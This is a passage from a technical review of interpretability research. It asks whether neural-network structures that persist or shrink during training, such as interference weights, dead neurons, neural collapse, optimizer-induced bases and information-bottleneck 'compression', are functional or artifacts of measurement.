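Ranadive and colleagues suggest that selectivity provides a crude shortcut at first. During the first few epochs, activations in the early layers were unusually similar to those near the output, which they took as a sign that the network was behaving almost linearly. Later layers could then have used class information directly from the early layers, through connections that skip the layers between. The similarity soon fell to a low level. The timing fits this explanation, but it doesn't show that the shortcut made early selectivity useful.

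Two other results suggest a smaller role for early selectivity. Even in the first epochs, removing the most selective neurons from the early and middle layers did less damage than removing neurons at random. And a penalty on selectivity one-twentieth as strong as the one in the main experiment had little effect, even when it applied from the start. The network may need only part of the early burst of selectivity.

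A brain-inspired simulation is a clearer but less direct example of a temporary role. Von Economo neurons are large cells in parts of the human brain linked to social behaviour, and one form of dementia destroys them early. In *Von Economo neurons enable reliable social skill acquisition*, Keskin (2026) trained networks of 2,000 simulated neurons to distinguish high from low activity in their input. Some networks had 40 extra neurons, modelled loosely on Von Economo cells, which connected the input directly to the output.

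Forty-nine of 50 networks learned the task with the extra neurons, compared with 35 of 50 without them. The successful networks in the two groups were about equally accurate, at 99.0% and 98.6%, so comparing only these would have hidden the benefit. Keskin then removed the extra neurons from 20 trained networks. Sixteen were unaffected, three became slightly less accurate, and one dropped from 98.9% to 62.0% accuracy. Keskin calls the neurons "acquisition scaffolds" because they make learning more reliable but are mostly dispensable afterwards.

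The timing experiments are harder to interpret.

| When the extra neurons were removed | Networks that failed to learn |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0 of 13 |
| After epoch 5 | 2 of 13 |
| After epoch 10 | 1 of 12 |
| After epoch 25 | 1 of 12 |
| After epoch 50, the end of training | 0 of 12 |

Keskin argues that networks come to depend on the extra neurons partway through training. This fits the result for one network, which learned the task when it never had those neurons but failed when it lost them at epoch 5. But the numbers are very small, and the first row conflicts with the main experiment. If 30% of networks fail without the extra neurons, the chance of no failures in 13 networks is about 1%.

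Keskin also didn't test whether any direct connection from input to output would have worked as well. The simulation is therefore better evidence that a shortcut helps during learning than that Von Economo neurons are special. The experimenter removed the extra neurons, so the simulation doesn't show training shrinking them. It does show that a part can make a network more likely to learn at all, even if the finished network doesn't need it.

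The shrinkage inference can be kept by limiting it to the finished network, where these parts do little, but its conclusion then changes from "accidental" to "no longer needed". An engineer who takes "accidental" literally might leave them out of the next training run, which could then fail or produce a worse network.

### Information in a shrinking remainder

A pattern can shrink almost to nothing and still contain a lot of information. For example, when an image classifier keeps training after it has fitted every training example, the activations in the last layer before the output move towards a single point for each label. Researchers call this neural collapse. They often measure it by the variation within each class relative to the variation between classes, which falls towards zero.

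Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, tested whether the remaining variation within a class is just noise that training is removing. They used CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. They merged the classes into five pairs, such as airplanes with dogs and cats with ships, and gave both classes in a pair the same label. They then trained a ResNet-18 classifier on these five labels, without ever giving it the original ten.

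The activations first formed ten clusters, one for each original class, and later collapsed into five. But each of the five still contained two smaller clusters, which matched two of the original classes. Yang and colleagues separated these with a clustering method that didn't use the original labels, then trained a linear classifier on the resulting groups. The classifier sorted new images into the original ten classes with over 93% accuracy, close to that of a network trained on all ten labels. The smaller clusters were still visible after 1,000 epochs.

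Training can shrink the difference between two groups without making it harder to detect. Suppose the activations for airplanes and dogs are centred 10 units apart, and each group has a typical spread of 1. If training shrinks both numbers by a factor of 1,000, the variance falls by a factor of a million. The groups are still ten spreads apart, so a classifier can separate them as well as before. A plot of the variance would show it almost vanishing, but would not show that the information had survived.

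Yang and colleagues found the effect in two families of image classifier, ResNet and DenseNet, but not in a third, VGG. Its strength depended on the learning rate, the weight decay, and how different the merged classes were. For example, when they used the official broad categories of CIFAR-100, a similar data set with 100 classes, bicycles and motorcycles stayed mixed together but were separate from buses and trains.

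A defender can reply, with good reason, that the network may not use all the information a researcher can recover from it. The training loss rewards the network for recognising "airplane or dog", but not for telling airplanes from dogs. The smaller clusters could be a by-product of similar images producing similar activations. Yang and colleagues proved that gradient descent can create such clusters in a simplified network with one hidden layer, even though both groups have the same label.

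The recovery test can't rule out that the network uses the distinction between airplanes and dogs. An ablation could test this by moving the two clusters onto the same point, while preserving the variation within each, and checking whether the five-way answers change. If they don't, what remains of the distinction has no function in the original task, as the shrinkage inference concludes. Even then, the remainder would not be mere noise, because someone who reused the network to tell airplanes from dogs would need little further training.

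## When does training keep something useless?

Training can keep a useless structure because nothing pushes against it, as with conserved quantities and slow decay, or because removing it would damage something useful. Interference weights survive for the second reason. They are unwanted connections that arise from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them partly overlapping directions. Activity in one feature then affects the others.

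### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a model has to copy three numbers but can pass only two numbers from its input to its output. It gives each feature i a direction w_i in a plane and computes

output_i = ReLU(U_i1 x_1 + U_i2 x_2 + U_i3 x_3), where U_ij = w_i · w_j

Here x_j is the size of feature j, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The ideal U has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, but three directions in a plane can't all be at right angles to each other. One compromise is to place them 120 degrees apart, each with length 1.

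| | From feature 1 | From feature 2 | From feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **To output 1** | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| **To output 2** | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| **To output 3** | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

If only feature 1 is present, with size 1, the three sums are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU sets the negative values to 0, so the output is correct. If features 1 and 2 are both present with size 1, outputs 1 and 2 are each 0.5 instead of 1.

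If each feature appears independently in 10% of examples, always with size 1, the average squared error, added up over the three outputs, is 0.0165. The model could avoid all interference by putting features 1 and 2 at right angles and ignoring feature 3, but the error would rise to 0.1, so the model does better with the overlap. However, deleting any one of the −0.5s would lower the error to 0.0135, and deleting all six would lower it to zero.

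Training can't delete the −0.5s, because it adjusts the six numbers that make up the three directions, not the nine entries in the table. Weight decay can't remove them either, because shortening every direction by 5% shrinks every entry, useful or harmful, by about 10%. Under the persistence inference, the −0.5s would count as functional because training keeps them, which is a case of false credit.

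In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied a larger model of this type, with 100 features in 20 dimensions. They trained it twice with different random seeds and compared the two versions of U. The real weights, which connect each feature to its own output, were clearly positive in both, but the interference weights in one model were unrelated to those in the other.

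Those models had stopped training early. When Olah and colleagues trained them for longer, the real weights came to agree perfectly between the two models. The interference weights became more structured, but they didn't disappear and still differed between the models. In one fully trained example, the features formed pentagons, with angles of 72 or 144 degrees between them. For directions of length 1, that gives interference weights of about 0.31 and −0.81. A researcher might see such a regular pattern as a sign of design and take its stability over training as confirmation.

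Olah and colleagues describe their note as very preliminary and ask readers to have low confidence in all of it. A later paper, *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), supports the main point with a closely matching toy model. The paper ranks the model's connections by estimated importance and deletes the lowest-ranked ones, which at some settings gives a lower loss than the intact model.

### A connection that only does harm

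Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for interference in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, trained on English text and code. Its vocabulary of 4,096 tokens gives about 16.8 million direct connections from the current token to a possible next token. Two tables containing only about 2.1 million numbers determine all of these connections, which pass through 256 dimensions, so training can't set each connection separately.

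The researchers call these connections virtual weights, because each is a product of the model's actual weights. They also included connections through the attention and feed-forward layers. For the feed-forward layer they used a transcoder, a separate network that imitates the layer using features that are easier to interpret. This gave 331 million virtual weights in all, which they scored in two ways:

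- **Effectiveness** is how much a weight changes the model's predictions, for better or worse.
- **Helpfulness** is how much the average loss would rise if the weight were removed. It is negative for a harmful weight.

For a weight w that acts directly on the score of token j, the effectiveness is

½ × w² × average of s² p_j (1 − p_j)

where s is how active the source of the connection is and p_j is the probability the model gives to token j. Suppose a source is active, with s = 1, at one position in 1,000. A weight of 3 towards a token with a probability of one in a million has an effectiveness of 0.0000000045. A weight of 1 towards a token with a probability of 20% has an effectiveness of 0.00008. The smaller weight is nearly 18,000 times as effective.

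The helpfulness of the same kind of weight is the average of

ln(1 − p_j (1 − e^(−sw))) + (sw if j is the correct next token, otherwise 0)

If token j never follows the source in the data, the second term is always zero. The logarithm is negative for any positive weight, so the weight can only do harm.

Turner and colleagues found a clear example in how the model completes the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". After the token "IN", the correct next token is "E", but the largest direct virtual weight from "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. That weight is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". Ranking the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size drops "utions" out of the top few and raises "E" to second place.

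Removing such a weight would barely lower the loss. With the earlier figures of 3 for the weight and one in a million for the probability, the reduction would be about a millionth of a nat each time the source token appeared. Even a small benefit elsewhere from the same actual weights would outweigh that.

Removing the least effective 70% of the model's virtual weights raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, and removing the least effective 85% raised it by less than 0.1 nats. This order worked far better than removing the smallest weights first. Some of the removed weights were useful, though. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% were helpful on average and 12.7% had no effect. The rest, about 40%, were harmful on average, though many of these estimates were too close to zero to be sure of the sign. The total help in the sample was about 13 times the total harm.

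We can't tell from this experiment how long interference lasts, because Turner and colleagues scored the weights only at the final checkpoint. The loss was still falling then, so the "utions" weight might have been growing or disappearing. They also trained without weight decay, so some of the weight could be left over from the random starting values, although decay could not have removed the part that useful directions share. The transformer is good evidence that harmful connections exist in a trained language model, but the evidence that further training doesn't remove them comes from the toy models.

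### Is a harmful by-product accidental?

The "utions" weight isn't functional in the loss sense, because removing it would lower the loss. If superposition is the cause, the weight isn't functional in the historical sense either, because training favoured a useful set of directions and the weight came with them, much like a spandrel in biology. It is reasonable to call that one connection accidental.

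Chance decides which features interfere in a particular run, which is why two random seeds give different interference weights. But some interference is unavoidable with any seed when three features share a plane, because three directions in a plane can't all be at right angles to each other. Inferring that something is functional because it persists through training is therefore right for the arrangement of directions, which lowers the loss, but wrong for many of the connections that result from it.

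Architecture also affects how much interference there is. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025) spreads a fixed number of weights over more neurons, which reduces interference and improves performance. This suggests that interference hurts performance, although the wider networks may have other advantages.

Overlap can also be useful. If two features always appear together, they can point in the same direction. Each then supplies half of the other's output, so each direction needs a squared length of 0.5 instead of 1. Deleting the connection between them would make both outputs too small. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) calls this constructive interference and finds it in small networks trained with weight decay, which favours solutions with smaller weights.

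Olah and colleagues discuss two definitions of interference, which classify this shared connection differently. The first defines interference as the difference between a weight and its value in an ideal, uncompressed circuit. An ideal copying circuit has no connection between different features, so the shared connection is interference. The second depends on whether removing the weight would raise the loss. Removing the shared connection would, so under this definition it is real. The second definition is the right one for deciding whether a pattern is functional in the sense that it helps lower the loss.

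An accidental connection isn't necessarily safe to ignore. Olah and colleagues mention the hypothesis that interference is one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a network give wrong answers. They think alignment researchers can probably set interference aside, but they aren't fully convinced.

Separating interference from the real circuit is still difficult. One proposed method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, splits a network's weights into components that each do one job. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), nobody has tested whether the method can separate interference in a network where the true interference is known.

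### Neurons that never activate

Some useless structure survives training because the loss gradient on it is zero. A ReLU neuron with input x, incoming weight w and bias b outputs ReLU(wx + b). If wx + b is negative for every training example, the neuron is "dead", meaning that its output is always zero, and so are the gradients on its weights and bias.

Weight decay can shrink a dead neuron's weights without bringing it back. Suppose inputs range from 0 to 1, the weight is 2 and the bias is −3. The sum then lies between −3 and −1. If decay halves the weight and bias, the sum lies between −1.5 and −0.5, and the neuron still never activates. Without decay, the weights would never move, just as the red-label weight never moves in the courier model.

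If decay acts only on the bias, the bias rises from −3 to −2 after about 0.4 decay timescales, and the neuron then begins to respond to the largest inputs. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, used this effect deliberately. They started every neuron with a bias so negative that none activated, then applied weight decay to the biases. Once the neurons began to activate, the loss gradient could train them, and they became useful.

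Dead neurons can be very common. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) examined OPT, a family of language models with ReLU neurons. In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, more than 70% of the neurons never activated on over 20 million tokens of varied text. These neurons were all in the first half of the network, and larger models had more of them. But 20 million tokens is a small sample for a model of this size, and Voita and colleagues point out that some of the neurons might respond to patterns too rare to appear in it.

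*Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) studies models trained with a penalty on neuron activity, which makes them faster to run. It counts a neuron as dead for a step if it doesn't activate on any of that step's roughly one million tokens. At the recommended penalty, over 30% of neurons were dead, and that share settled after about 1,000 steps. The paper reports preliminary signs that reviving neurons would improve performance, so leaving them dead probably wasted capacity.

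In extreme cases, dead neurons can keep the layers below them from changing. *Asymmetric Activations Keep Sinking Preactivations* (2026) trains networks on hundreds of tasks in a row. In seven of ten runs with an image network, every neuron in the last hidden layer was dead by task 490. The gradient has to pass through that layer to reach the earlier ones, so none of the hidden layers could still learn from the loss. Unless weight decay eroded it, whatever the earlier layers had learned would then persist, whether or not it was useful.

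A neuron can also receive little training without being completely silent. In their study of the Muon optimizer, Dewulf and colleagues count a neuron as dead only if both its learning signal and its updates stay small. They warn that a neuron with small updates for part of training may still contribute to the output. In the public models they inspected, dead neurons were most common in the early layers.

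### Neurons that share features by chance

Many neurons respond to several unrelated features, such as dogs and airplanes. The usual explanation for these "polysemantic" neurons is that the network has more features to represent than neurons. *What Causes Polysemanticity* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the random starting weights can also cause features to share a neuron, even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

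Their toy model, which they explain more fully in *Incidental polysemanticity*, learns to copy one feature at a time through a hidden layer. A penalty on activity pushes every nonzero weight towards zero with a constant strength c. The loss pushes a weight w away from zero with a strength proportional to

(1 − L²) × w

where L² is the sum of the squared weights for that feature. With c = 0.01 and L² = 0.9, a weight of 0.2 gets a push of 0.02 away from zero and grows. A weight of 0.05 gets a push of only 0.005 and shrinks. Over time, each feature usually ends up on the single neuron where it had the largest starting weight.

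Two features sometimes start with their largest weights on the same neuron. With n features and m neurons, the expected number of such pairs is

n(n − 1) / (2m)

With 100 features and 1,000 neurons, about five pairs of features start out sharing a neuron. Whether a pair keeps sharing depends on the signs of its two weights. If the signs are the same, each feature wrongly activates the other's output, and the loss pushes at least one of them off the neuron. If the signs are opposite, the features can share the neuron without any error. For example, if the weights are 1 and −1, feature 1 produces a sum of 1 for its own output and −1 for the other, which ReLU turns into zero. About half of the pairs should therefore remain, and experiments with the toy model roughly confirmed this.

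The neuron shared by the dog and airplane features is functional, and ablating it would hurt both. Putting them on the same neuron has no function, because separate neurons would do equally well. Once the features share a neuron, separating them would not lower the loss. A researcher who sees the pairing persist might assume it is functional and look for something that dogs and airplanes have in common.

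A commenter on the report objected that the result probably depends on never showing two features together. If both features were present in the example above, they would cancel and both outputs would be zero, so the loss would penalize the sharing. The researchers agreed that this needed testing but replied that most unrelated features rarely occur together in practice.

Jermyn and colleagues' earlier experiments partly answer the objection. Their models had 512 features and 1,024 neurons, and on average eight features were present at once. Changing the learning rate greatly changed the number of neurons that responded to only one feature, but it didn't change the loss. At the highest rate, 503 of the features each had exactly one neuron to itself. At low rates, many neurons responded to a large share of the features, even though training continued long after the loss stopped improving.

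On a different task, models with more single-feature neurons had a lower loss, so the sharing of neurons between features can persist even when it does some harm. These experiments don't show that chance collisions cause the sharing, since most of the shared neurons responded to far more than two features.

It is still unclear how much sharing in real language models arises this way. Some apparent cases may not involve unrelated features. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy* (2026) points out that a neuron can seem to represent several concepts because it responds to one word with several meanings, such as "bank".

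### Patterns created by the optimizer

In transformers, layers communicate through a shared list of numbers called the residual stream. In practice, a few positions in the list have much larger values than the rest. In theory, no position should be special, because rotating the whole list, and rotating every weight matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, leaves the network's outputs unchanged.

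In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) studied a model with 200 million parameters. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 positions had extreme values. To measure how concentrated the activity was in a few positions, they used kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. Kurtosis is about 3 if features point in random directions, and would be about 1,280 if all the activity were in a single position.

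Rotating the trained model barely changed its loss. Elhage and colleagues then trained new models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. These models performed as well as the original, but the kurtosis of their residual streams was almost exactly 3. The network therefore doesn't need its features to align with individual positions, and Elhage and colleagues describe this alignment as a side effect. The features that produce the large values may still be useful.

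Elhage and colleagues suspected the Adam optimizer because it scales the step for each weight separately, which makes its path depend on the choice of coordinates even though the loss does not. If the gradient for two weights is (1, 0.1), plain gradient descent moves the first weight ten times as far as the second. Adam's first step moves both by about the same amount, in the direction (1, 1). If the coordinates are rotated by 45 degrees, Adam's first step is instead in the direction (1, 0), measured in the original coordinates.

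Caples and Neuhaus, in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, tested whether the optimizer causes this alignment by training the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories with two optimizers. With Adam, the kurtosis rose throughout training and ended more than 100 above the value for random directions. With stochastic gradient descent, it stayed at about that value, even though the model reached the same loss. This is strong evidence that Adam causes the alignment, at least in a small model. Because the alignment kept growing, it is also a harder case for the persistence inference than a pattern that merely survives.

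A commenter guessed that the alignment would remain if training switched from Adam, which causes it, to stochastic gradient descent, which has nothing that would remove it. Adam was useful because it reached the same loss in about a sixteenth as many steps, so the alignment, like interference, seems to be a by-product of something that helps.

Adam's dependence on coordinates can change what an attention head computes. In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Devender Singh (2026) trained transformers whose attention heads initially computed the same function in rotated coordinates. The heads stayed equivalent under plain gradient descent but diverged at the first step under Adam. By the end of training with Adam, their combined query and key weights, which determine where a head attends, differed by 56%.

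In a simpler task, many matrices fitted the data equally well, and the goal was to recover the one that had generated the data. Adam's error was about 0.57, compared with 0.20 for a version that uses one shared scale for all the weights. The choice of coordinates influenced which solution training found, even though it had no function.

### Traces of earlier training

A network can also keep a record of its training history in properties that don't affect its current outputs. Ger and Barak (2026), in *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs*, studied recurrent networks, which process a sequence by feeding their activity back into themselves. In their simplest version, four vectors describe the whole network: m for the input, u and v for the feedback, and z for the output. If the neurons are linear, the output depends only on four overlaps between these vectors:

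z·m, z·u, v·m and v·u

The overlaps m·u and z·v, and the lengths of the four vectors, have no effect on the loss. Ger and Barak built two networks that matched on the four overlaps that do affect the loss but differed on some that don't. The networks gave identical outputs, even with noise added to the input. When training began, they learned differently, and only one got stuck on a plateau for a while.

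Whether the invisible overlaps keep a trace of earlier training depends on how the network is trained. Ger and Barak trained a linear network on task A, then task B, then task A again. Under plain gradient descent, a conserved quantity forced the invisible overlaps back to their original values, so they held no trace of task B. Adding noise to the training targets or using Adam broke the conservation. With noise, the invisible overlaps drifted while the visible ones stayed nearly the same.

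In nonlinear networks, some of the invisible overlaps begin to affect the output, but others remain invisible. Ger and Barak simulated ten pairs of such networks, using equations for the overlaps instead of training every weight. One network in each pair first learned to store a signal, and the other learned to add up its input over time. Then both learned the same final task. After Ger and Barak added a little noise to the measurements, a classifier could still identify which task a network had learned first from the invisible overlaps, but it did no better than chance with the visible ones.

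These traces do nothing for the current task, so it would be wrong to infer from their persistence that they lower the current loss. But they can change how the network learns the next task. An ablation test based only on the current loss would miss this effect, just as it would miss the value of the spare neurons that helped an addition network learn subtraction.

Some of a training run's hidden history is stored in the optimizer rather than the weights. Adam sets the size of each step by dividing a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. Averages of 1 and 1 give the same ratio as averages of 0.1 and 0.01. But if the next gradient is 1, the second pair produces a step about 1.8 times as large with common settings. Two runs with identical weights can therefore diverge when training continues on the same data.

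Qinyou Wang (2026), in *Fiber Fingerprints of Hidden Learning-State Dynamics*, developed a general theory of such differences and tested parts of it while fine-tuning two language models with about 7 billion parameters. In Mistral-7B, whether hidden differences in Adam's averages became visible depended on the data that came next. A related test on Qwen2.5-7B was inconclusive.

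## Can the trend come from the measurement?

A pattern's measured size can fall even when the network has lost nothing. The best-known example comes from a dispute over whether networks discard irrelevant information about their inputs during training.

The idea comes from the information bottleneck, a theory of how to compress a signal while keeping what a prediction needs. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, applied it to small networks that sorted patterns of 12 ones and zeros into two classes. At each stage of training, they estimated how much information every layer carried about the input and about the correct label. Their measure was mutual information:

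I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T)

H(X) is the uncertainty about the input before anyone sees the layer's activations T, and H(X|T) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The input is one of 4,096 equally likely patterns, so H(X) is 12 bits. A layer that responds differently to every pattern has 12 bits of information about the input, while a layer that only splits the patterns into two equal groups has 1 bit.

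In 50 networks with different random starting weights, information about the label rose during the first few hundred epochs. Information about the input then fell slowly for thousands of epochs. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called this second phase compression and believed it largely explained why deep networks don't overfit. They attributed the compression to noise from training on random batches, since they used no weight decay.

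This argument applies the shrinkage inference to a whole layer, because it treats the information that training removes as irrelevant detail. But the same paper found that in networks trained on only 5% of the input patterns, compression also removed much of the information about the label.

### Why the answer depends on the bins

The true mutual information between the input and each layer hardly changes in these networks. Their hidden units use the tanh function, which maps every number to a value between −1 and 1 and never gives two different numbers the same output. Barring rare coincidences, each input pattern produces different activations, so every layer has 12 bits of information about the input throughout training. If the inputs vary continuously, the information is generally infinite.

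To get a number that changes during training, researchers have to ignore fine differences between activations, either by rounding them into bins or by treating them as noisy. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used 30 equal bins between −1 and 1, although the networks themselves did not round their activations.

In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019), an updated version of a 2018 conference paper, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues argued that the compression came mainly from combining these bins with tanh. They illustrated this with a single neuron that outputs tanh(wx), where x is normally distributed with variance 1. With 30 bins, the measured information is as follows.

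| Weight w | Measured information about x |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6 bits |
| 1 | 4.9 bits |
| 10 | 2.0 bits |
| 100 | 1.2 bits |

When w is 0.1, most outputs are close to zero and share a few bins. When w is 1, they spread over all 30 bins. When w is 100, nearly all of them land in the first or last bin, so the bin shows little more than the sign of x. Different inputs still produce different outputs, so the neuron has lost no information. Weights usually grow during training, and this growth alone can make the measured information rise and then fall.

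Saxe and colleagues also spaced the bins evenly along the neuron's input instead of its output. Compression then disappeared from most layers of the same kind of network.

ReLU units have no upper limit, so their large outputs don't pile up in a final bin. When Saxe and colleagues replaced tanh with ReLU, the hidden layers showed no compression, and the networks still generalised well. They got the same result with a larger network trained on handwritten digits, using a different way of estimating the information. Tanh networks trained on 30% of the 12-bit patterns compressed while overfitting. Tanh networks also compressed just as much when every step used the whole training set, so batch noise wasn't causing the compression.

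One of their experiments does support a narrower version of the original idea. They trained a linear network on a task with 30 relevant inputs and 70 irrelevant ones. Information about the irrelevant inputs rose at first, then fell while the network was still learning the task. Training therefore removed useless information, even though the measure of total information about the input showed no compression.

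### What the compression curves measured

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied on the public conference review site OpenReview that the critics "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly" (quoted in Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen, 2022, *Information Bottleneck*). Their reply included a ReLU network that did show both phases. Saxe and colleagues tried two more estimation methods and still found no compression in their own ReLU networks, but another group later reported both phases in the network from the reply.

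In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) avoided some of the difficulty by making noise part of the network. They added a small random number to each hidden unit's output, both during and after training, so the mutual information was finite and could really change. In a tanh network, it fell as the activations for inputs from the same class clustered so closely that the noise blurred them together.

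The binned measure followed clustering too, including in ordinary networks without noise. The original curves therefore showed a real change in how the activations were arranged, but not a loss of information. Goldfeld and colleagues also found compression in a linear network, so saturation is only one possible cause.

To test whether the network needed compression, they then added a constraint on the weights that kept most units from saturating. Compression almost disappeared, and test accuracy was 98%, compared with 97% without the constraint. In the unconstrained network, the test loss began to rise at about epoch 3,200 while some layers were still compressing. This is only one small task, but it is better evidence about function than the curves, because the researchers intervened on the compression.

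Lorenzen and colleagues removed the estimation problem in another way. They trained networks whose activations could take only 256 values, so the rounding was part of the computation and they could calculate the information exactly. On the original task, the tanh network compressed in its last hidden layer, while the ReLU network did not compress in any. A ReLU network that had to pass images of digits through two neurons compressed slightly, but wider networks lost almost no information. They had hoped to settle the controversy but concluded that whether a network compresses depends on its architecture.

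Binning methods that adapt to the activations have given more favourable results. In *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019) found compression without saturation, and more compression when they penalised large weights. The amount varied widely with the random starting weights, and only compression in the last layer was associated with better generalisation.

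Researchers still disagree about when and why networks compress. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) attributes the compression in tanh networks to injected randomness, but reports clear compression phases under a new definition of the trade-off. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) links late compression to shrinking variation within each class, which fits Goldfeld and colleagues' account. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) applies information bottleneck theory to language models, but notes evidence that networks can generalise without compression. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reviews earlier work that found a compression phase in some ReLU networks but not in others.

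Saxe and colleagues seem to be right that compression is neither universal nor necessary for generalisation. Goldfeld and colleagues give the best explanation of what the curves were measuring. Even tight clustering doesn't prove that the distinctions within a cluster are gone, since Yang and colleagues recovered the original classes from image classifiers that had merged them.

### Shrinking weights that do the same work

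Weight sizes need no estimation, but they can mislead too. Consider a ReLU neuron with incoming weight w, bias b and outgoing weight v. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number c multiplies its output by c, so

(v/c) × ReLU(cwx + cb) = v × ReLU(wx + b)

The network computes the same function for every positive c. Suppose w is 2, b is 0, v is 3 and c is 0.1.

| Measure, for an input of 1 | Before | After |
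|---|---|---|
| Incoming weight | 2 | 0.2 |
| Outgoing weight | 3 | 30 |
| Neuron's activation | 2 | 0.2 |
| Incoming weight × outgoing weight | 6 | 6 |
| Fall in the output if the neuron is removed | 6 | 6 |

Someone tracking the incoming weight would see it shrink by 90%. If c were 10 instead, the incoming weight would grow and the outgoing one would shrink. Changes like this occur in real training because weight decay tends to even out the sizes of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights.

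Estimated information has the same weakness. Saxe and colleagues pointed this out for a linear network, where the same rescaling leaves the output unchanged. If the input has variance 1 and the researcher adds noise with variance σ² to the hidden unit for the sake of the calculation, the information is

½ log₂(1 + c²w²/σ²)

With w = 3 and σ = 1, the measured information falls from 1.7 bits when c is 1 to 0.06 bits when c is 0.1, although the network gives the same answers.

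Multiplying the incoming and outgoing sizes together avoids the problem, and so does measuring the effect of an ablation. Multiplying a weight by its gradient also works, because making the weight ten times smaller makes its gradient ten times larger. Each term in the movement-pruning score is such a product, so the score doesn't depend on how a neuron's strength is split between its incoming and outgoing weights. Magnitude pruning does depend on this split, so it can delete different weights from two networks that compute the same function.

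Weight size is even less informative in front of a normalisation layer, where only the direction of the weight vector matters. Normalisation can also hide a real decline. Suppose a feature contributes 3 units to an activation vector of length 5, and later 6 units to a vector of length 30. Its raw size has doubled, but if the next layer first divides the vector by its length, the feature's contribution to that layer's input falls from 0.6 to 0.2. Measuring the feature after normalisation shows this decline, but the next layer's weights could have grown to make up for it. An ablation accounts for both changes because it measures the effect on the network's output.

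Correcting for scale doesn't remove every false trend. A residual can still fall because the learning rate is falling and there is less noise in the weights.

### Features that only seem to die

Tools that find features add errors of their own. In many crosscoders, the penalty on the length of each feature's direction can hide small features. Suppose a feature is active with strength 1 and its true size at some checkpoint is s. In a simplified version of the problem, the crosscoder chooses the length d that minimises

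(s − d)² + λd

where λ here is the strength of the penalty, not the weight decay coefficient. The best length is s − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.5, a feature of size 1 gets a length of 0.75, one of size 0.5 gets 0.25, and one of size 0.2 gets zero. If training shrank a feature from 0.5 to 0.2, it would seem to have disappeared.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) reports this error in a comparison of the language model Gemma 2 2B before and after chat training. In a crosscoder with a length penalty, 3,176 features appeared to exist only in the chat model, because their directions in the earlier model had almost no length. Minder and colleagues measured how well each feature, with its strength adjusted, explained the earlier model's activations, and found that most were not specific to the chat model.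 In some cases the penalty had removed the feature's direction, and in others the crosscoder had represented the same information with different features.

A crosscoder that limited how many features could be active, instead of penalising their lengths, largely avoided both errors. Minder and colleagues compared two models rather than a series of checkpoints, but a length penalty could cause the same errors in a series. Ge and colleagues' test with separate classifiers partly supports their Pythia results, because longer directions went with more accurate detection on average, but it can't rule out false deaths among individual features.

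Matching separate autoencoders has a different weakness. With Stecher and colleagues' threshold of 0.5, a drop in correlation from 0.51 to 0.49 would count as a death. Matching errors also accumulate. If each match succeeds 95% of the time for features that never change, about 26% of those features will seem to die at some point in six successive matches. Researchers could estimate this false death rate by training two autoencoders on the same checkpoint and trying to match their features.

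These errors probably affect rare features most. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four types of autoencoder they tested recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. All four explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, but they recovered mainly the most common features.

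Broad features may also have seemed to survive longer in Stecher and colleagues' study because the autoencoders found them more reliably at each checkpoint. A feature that becomes rarer during training could drop out of the autoencoder's dictionary while the network still uses it.

### Comparing with an untrained network

One control is to run the same tool on an untrained network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of both trained and random models. For a sample of 100 features from each autoencoder, a separate language model wrote an explanation of what activated the feature. The same language model then used the explanation to judge whether highlighted words in new passages activated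 the feature.

The explanations often worked about as well for random models as for trained ones, especially in the larger models. In a control where every word received fresh random numbers each time it appeared, the scores were close to chance. A random model can still produce features that are easy to explain, because it responds consistently to the same word. For example, two features from random models responded to the words "trainers" and "papers".

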